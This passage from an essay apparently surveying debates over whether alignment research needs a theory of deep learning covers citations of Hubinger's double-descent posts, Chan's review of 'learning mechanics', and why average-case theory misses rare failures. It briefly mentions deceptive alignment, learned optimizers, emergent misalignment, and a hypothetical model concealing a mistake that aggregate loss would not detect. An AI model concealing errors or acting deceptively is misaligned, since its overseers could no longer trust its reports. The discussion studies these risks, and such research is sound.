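| At least cited in another comment | 11 |
| Clearly used in an argument | 2 |
| Clearly built on | 0 |

Hubinger wrote both of the posts that clearly used double descent. In his follow-up post, the step from simplicity to large models depends on it, and in his 2022 talk on deceptive alignment, he used it as a reason to doubt that training strongly favours fast computation. Eight of the 17 other posts have titles about how networks generalize or which solutions training prefers, so some of them may use it too.

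The zero in the last row is misleading because a count of links to Hubinger's summary leaves out the clearest cases of work that built on double descent. Anthropic's study of memorized examples and the paper by Davies, Langosco and Krueger on grokking both built on the result, but neither is on the list. They are papers rather than forum posts, and the researchers didn't need Hubinger's summary to find the original experiments.

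Links do not show agreement either. Two issues of Rohin Shah's newsletter count as links, although Shah doubted that double descent mattered much for powerful AI. Sorting arguments would also miss some forms of influence. One reader commented that the post had shaped their AI timelines (forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive) "to a noticeable degree".

Indirect influence is harder to trace. When Mallen and Shlegeris discussed simplicity in 2025, they credited Carlsmith, who had cited the experiments by Mingard and colleagues. A count of direct citations would not link those experiments to the 2025 discussion.

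### Relevant work under other names

Some missing citations are real oversights. *alignment gaps*, a LessWrong post that compares four alignment topics with academic research, concludes that alignment preprints often fail to cite relevant papers that use different terminology. Its clearest example is the 2018 proposal for debate between AI systems. The proposal drew on complexity theory but did not mention about two decades of research on argumentative dialogue games, which specify what each side may claim and how the other may respond.

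A commenter objected that a paper on human psychology doesn't have to cite research on mice. The author answered that researchers should at least search briefly for similar work. That is a fair standard, but a keyword search is least likely to find related research when the two fields use different words.

Academics who study language models have made similar complaints. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how these academics reacted when researchers in mechanistic interpretability began publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, for example, argued that one paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents. None of these complaints is about the theory of generalization, but they show that finding an overlooked result takes someone who knows both literatures.

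### The case for learning mechanics

In April 2026, researchers argued publicly about whether alignment needs a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues had just proposed the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they expect. Like mechanics in physics, it would follow a process over time, describe large-scale averages, and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute.

Some researchers argue that theory could improve AI safety by aiding regulation. A technology is hard to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly, and a theory could identify the variables that matter in a large model. They also think theory could support mechanistic interpretability.

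Learning theory could test the assumptions of interpretability research. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory could establish when training produces networks like this. It could also explain why a mechanism forms, whereas interpretability researchers have mostly described mechanisms in trained networks.

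So far, the clearer influence runs from interpretability to theory. Interpretability researchers found induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated sequence, and worked out how a small network uses waves to add numbers. Theorists then tried to explain both findings. Simon and colleagues describe ways theory could influence interpretability, but much of that work is still only planned.

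They also acknowledge that their theory is far from questions about goals. They describe learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning, interpretability as its biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals as its psychology. They expect researchers to need all three, with interpretability connecting the other two.

### A sceptical review

Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC, replied on LessWrong within days in *Quick Paper Review* (2026). Chan is an alignment researcher who has worked at Redwood Research and at METR, which evaluates AI models. He wrote that, apart from "maybe 3-4 research groups", the independent AI safety field had "long since given up on hoping for a theory to understand deep learning".

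This impression is informed but not based on a survey, and it leaves out people at universities and AI companies. It fits a comment in which Chan credited three groups with distinctive theoretical insights: researchers on singular learning theory, theorists at the Alignment Research Center, and those working on computational mechanics, which studies what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. Funders were still interested, since the UK AI Security Institute had announced its alignment grants, some of them for learning theory, only two months earlier.

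Chan thought Simon and colleagues argued more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be useful. In his view, research in learning mechanics had mostly led to more research in the same field, which explained effects that experiments had already revealed. The notable exception was μP, the scaling rule that lets developers tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. Even that rule, he wrote, could have come from experiments or a toy model. Engineers had told him that academic theories of this kind were not useful for large language models.

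Simon and colleagues list more applications, including new optimizers, data attribution based on the neural tangent kernel, and scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data and computation. Chan's verdict is too harsh on data attribution, because kernel theory suggested the approximation behind TRAK. It is fairer on scaling laws, which researchers found by experiment and theorists still cannot derive for realistic models.

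Chan's objection about ambition matters more for alignment. He pointed out that learning mechanics is not meant to recover the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that model, not only about the typical result of training.

*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, by another LessWrong author, is equally critical of older theory. It argues that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions, takes the wrong limits and has the wrong objectives. The author still expects a useful theory to emerge, probably one that builds on singular learning theory.

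### A partial retraction

A few days after the review, Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of μP as the work of one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang, but then learned that Yang had built on earlier research at Google into how signals pass through random networks. Chan had missed that research partly because it shared the name "mean-field theory" with a different line of work that he already knew.

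The discovery convinced him that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. He now advises mathematically minded newcomers to start with mean-field theory and Tensor Programs. But he still thought theorists were far from explaining why large networks generalize or which features they learn.

A reader commented that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, since it only keeps the sizes of activations stable. Chan agreed that μP is not relevant to safety by itself. At most, it might stop people from using the neural tangent kernel as their toy model, and he doubted they were doing so anyway. He had mentioned μP only as a counterexample to the claim that theory has no successes. His retraction therefore adds a success for learning theory, but not an example of alignment researchers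 using it.

### Unfinished theories of the sun

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, whose comments had helped change Chan's mind, thought critics expected too much of an unfinished theory. In the discussion under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, he imagined physicists before the Second World War who wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the Earth. They understood the hydrogen atom fairly well, but not the plasma inside the sun. He argued that abandoning their methods for that reason would have been a mistake, because a theory explains only small parts of what people observe until most of it is in place.

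Chan replied that those physicists had achieved much more than this suggests. By the 1930s they knew what the sun was made of, knew of a likely source of its energy, and had identified white dwarfs and neutron stars as possible stellar remnants. He thought Lord Kelvin was a better comparison. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old, far too young to fit the evidence from biology. More work with the same physics could not have corrected the answer, because Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or the equivalence of mass and energy.

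Chan saw the random-label experiment of 2016 as a similar sign that theorists needed a new idea. He nevertheless wrote that he wanted "much more theory research" and complained that learning mechanics had become too modest. He and Vaintrob agreed that alignment could benefit from a theory but disagreed about which one deserved effort and how soon it should show results.

### The case for a theory of data

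A commenter on the review drew a different lesson from the same failures. Because they found deep learning theory impressive, they took its lack of connection to leading language models as a sign that much of the models' complexity may come from their data.

The commenter gave the example that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. But it is not clear how anyone could work this out in advance from only a function that scores attempts at each task. A theory of data would describe the structure that tasks share, so it might help predict which skills carry over from one task to another.

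Chan gave three replies:

- Learning theory was already sophisticated in 2016 and did not work then, so its sophistication today is poor evidence about where to look next. The random-label experiment had already shown that a theory must take account of the data.
- Simple models had been more productive than elaborate ones. Toy models of superposition led to variants of sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production.
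- If theories of learning have not been useful, there is little reason to assume that a theory of data would be.

Chan and the commenter also disagreed about the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learners do equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible problems. The commenter concluded that generalization must depend on structure shared by the training data and the new task. Chan answered that it must also depend on the learner's inductive bias, since a rock cannot generalize however much data it gets. Simon and colleagues likewise think researchers need both kinds of theory.

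Results from alignment research support that view. In CoinRun, the learner's bias mattered because the data fitted two goals. In emergent misalignment, a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data helped predict how far bad behaviour would spread. But that distance was calculated from the original model's activations, which depend on how the model learned as well as on its training data.

### Where the questions differ

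These accounts point to four mismatches between what theorists can predict and what alignment researchers want to know.

Alignment researchers worry about rare disasters, while the newer theory, as Simon and colleagues describe it, favours accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that an assistant will do something harmful in one request out of ten million. At a billion requests a day, that is 100 harmful actions, and the prediction does not cover how bad the worst of them will be. The classical bounds would not solve this. They are worst-case in the sense that they hold for any source of data, but they still limit only an average error.

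Alignment researchers do not always look for worst cases themselves. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no worst-case evaluation in the papers it sampled on reinforcement learning from human feedback or on mechanistic interpretability.

An aggregate statistic can also hide a particular goal. Suppose a test set of a billion words contains one place where an AI can either admit a mistake or conceal it. If a model's probability for the honest word falls from 0.99 to 0.01, its loss on that word rises by ln 99, or about 4.6, but its average loss over the test set rises by less than 0.000000005, which is far too small to detect with any scaling law.

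Another mismatch is that the usual bounds cover only data from the same source as the training data, not new situations. Suppose a model fails on every request of one kind and handles all others correctly. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the test data but 40% of requests after release, the error rises from 0.1% to 40%. If it never appears in the test data, the test error puts no limit on how often the model will fail after release. The displaced coin in CoinRun is an example of this last case.

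Finally, the two fields use "simple" in several incompatible ways. Simon and colleagues' list of open problems includes whether deep learning minimizes some precise measure of complexity and, if so, which one. The table gives examples for each of four measures that have appeared in arguments about alignment.

| Measure | Simple example | Complex example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest program | Trying every possible password | A long table of random answers |
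| Number of operations in a fixed circuit | Adding two numbers | Trying every possible password |
| Smoothness | A gentle slope | A tall square wave |
| Local learning coefficient | A solution that works with many weights set loosely | A solution that needs most weights set precisely |

A few lines of code can try every 100-bit password, but a circuit that uses each part only once would need a separate copy of the check for each password, about 10³⁰ copies. One commenter in the April discussion argued that circuit size, not program length, is the right measure of simplicity for neural networks. If so, the short description of search is weak evidence that training will produce learned optimizers, as a reader of Hubinger's posts had also argued.
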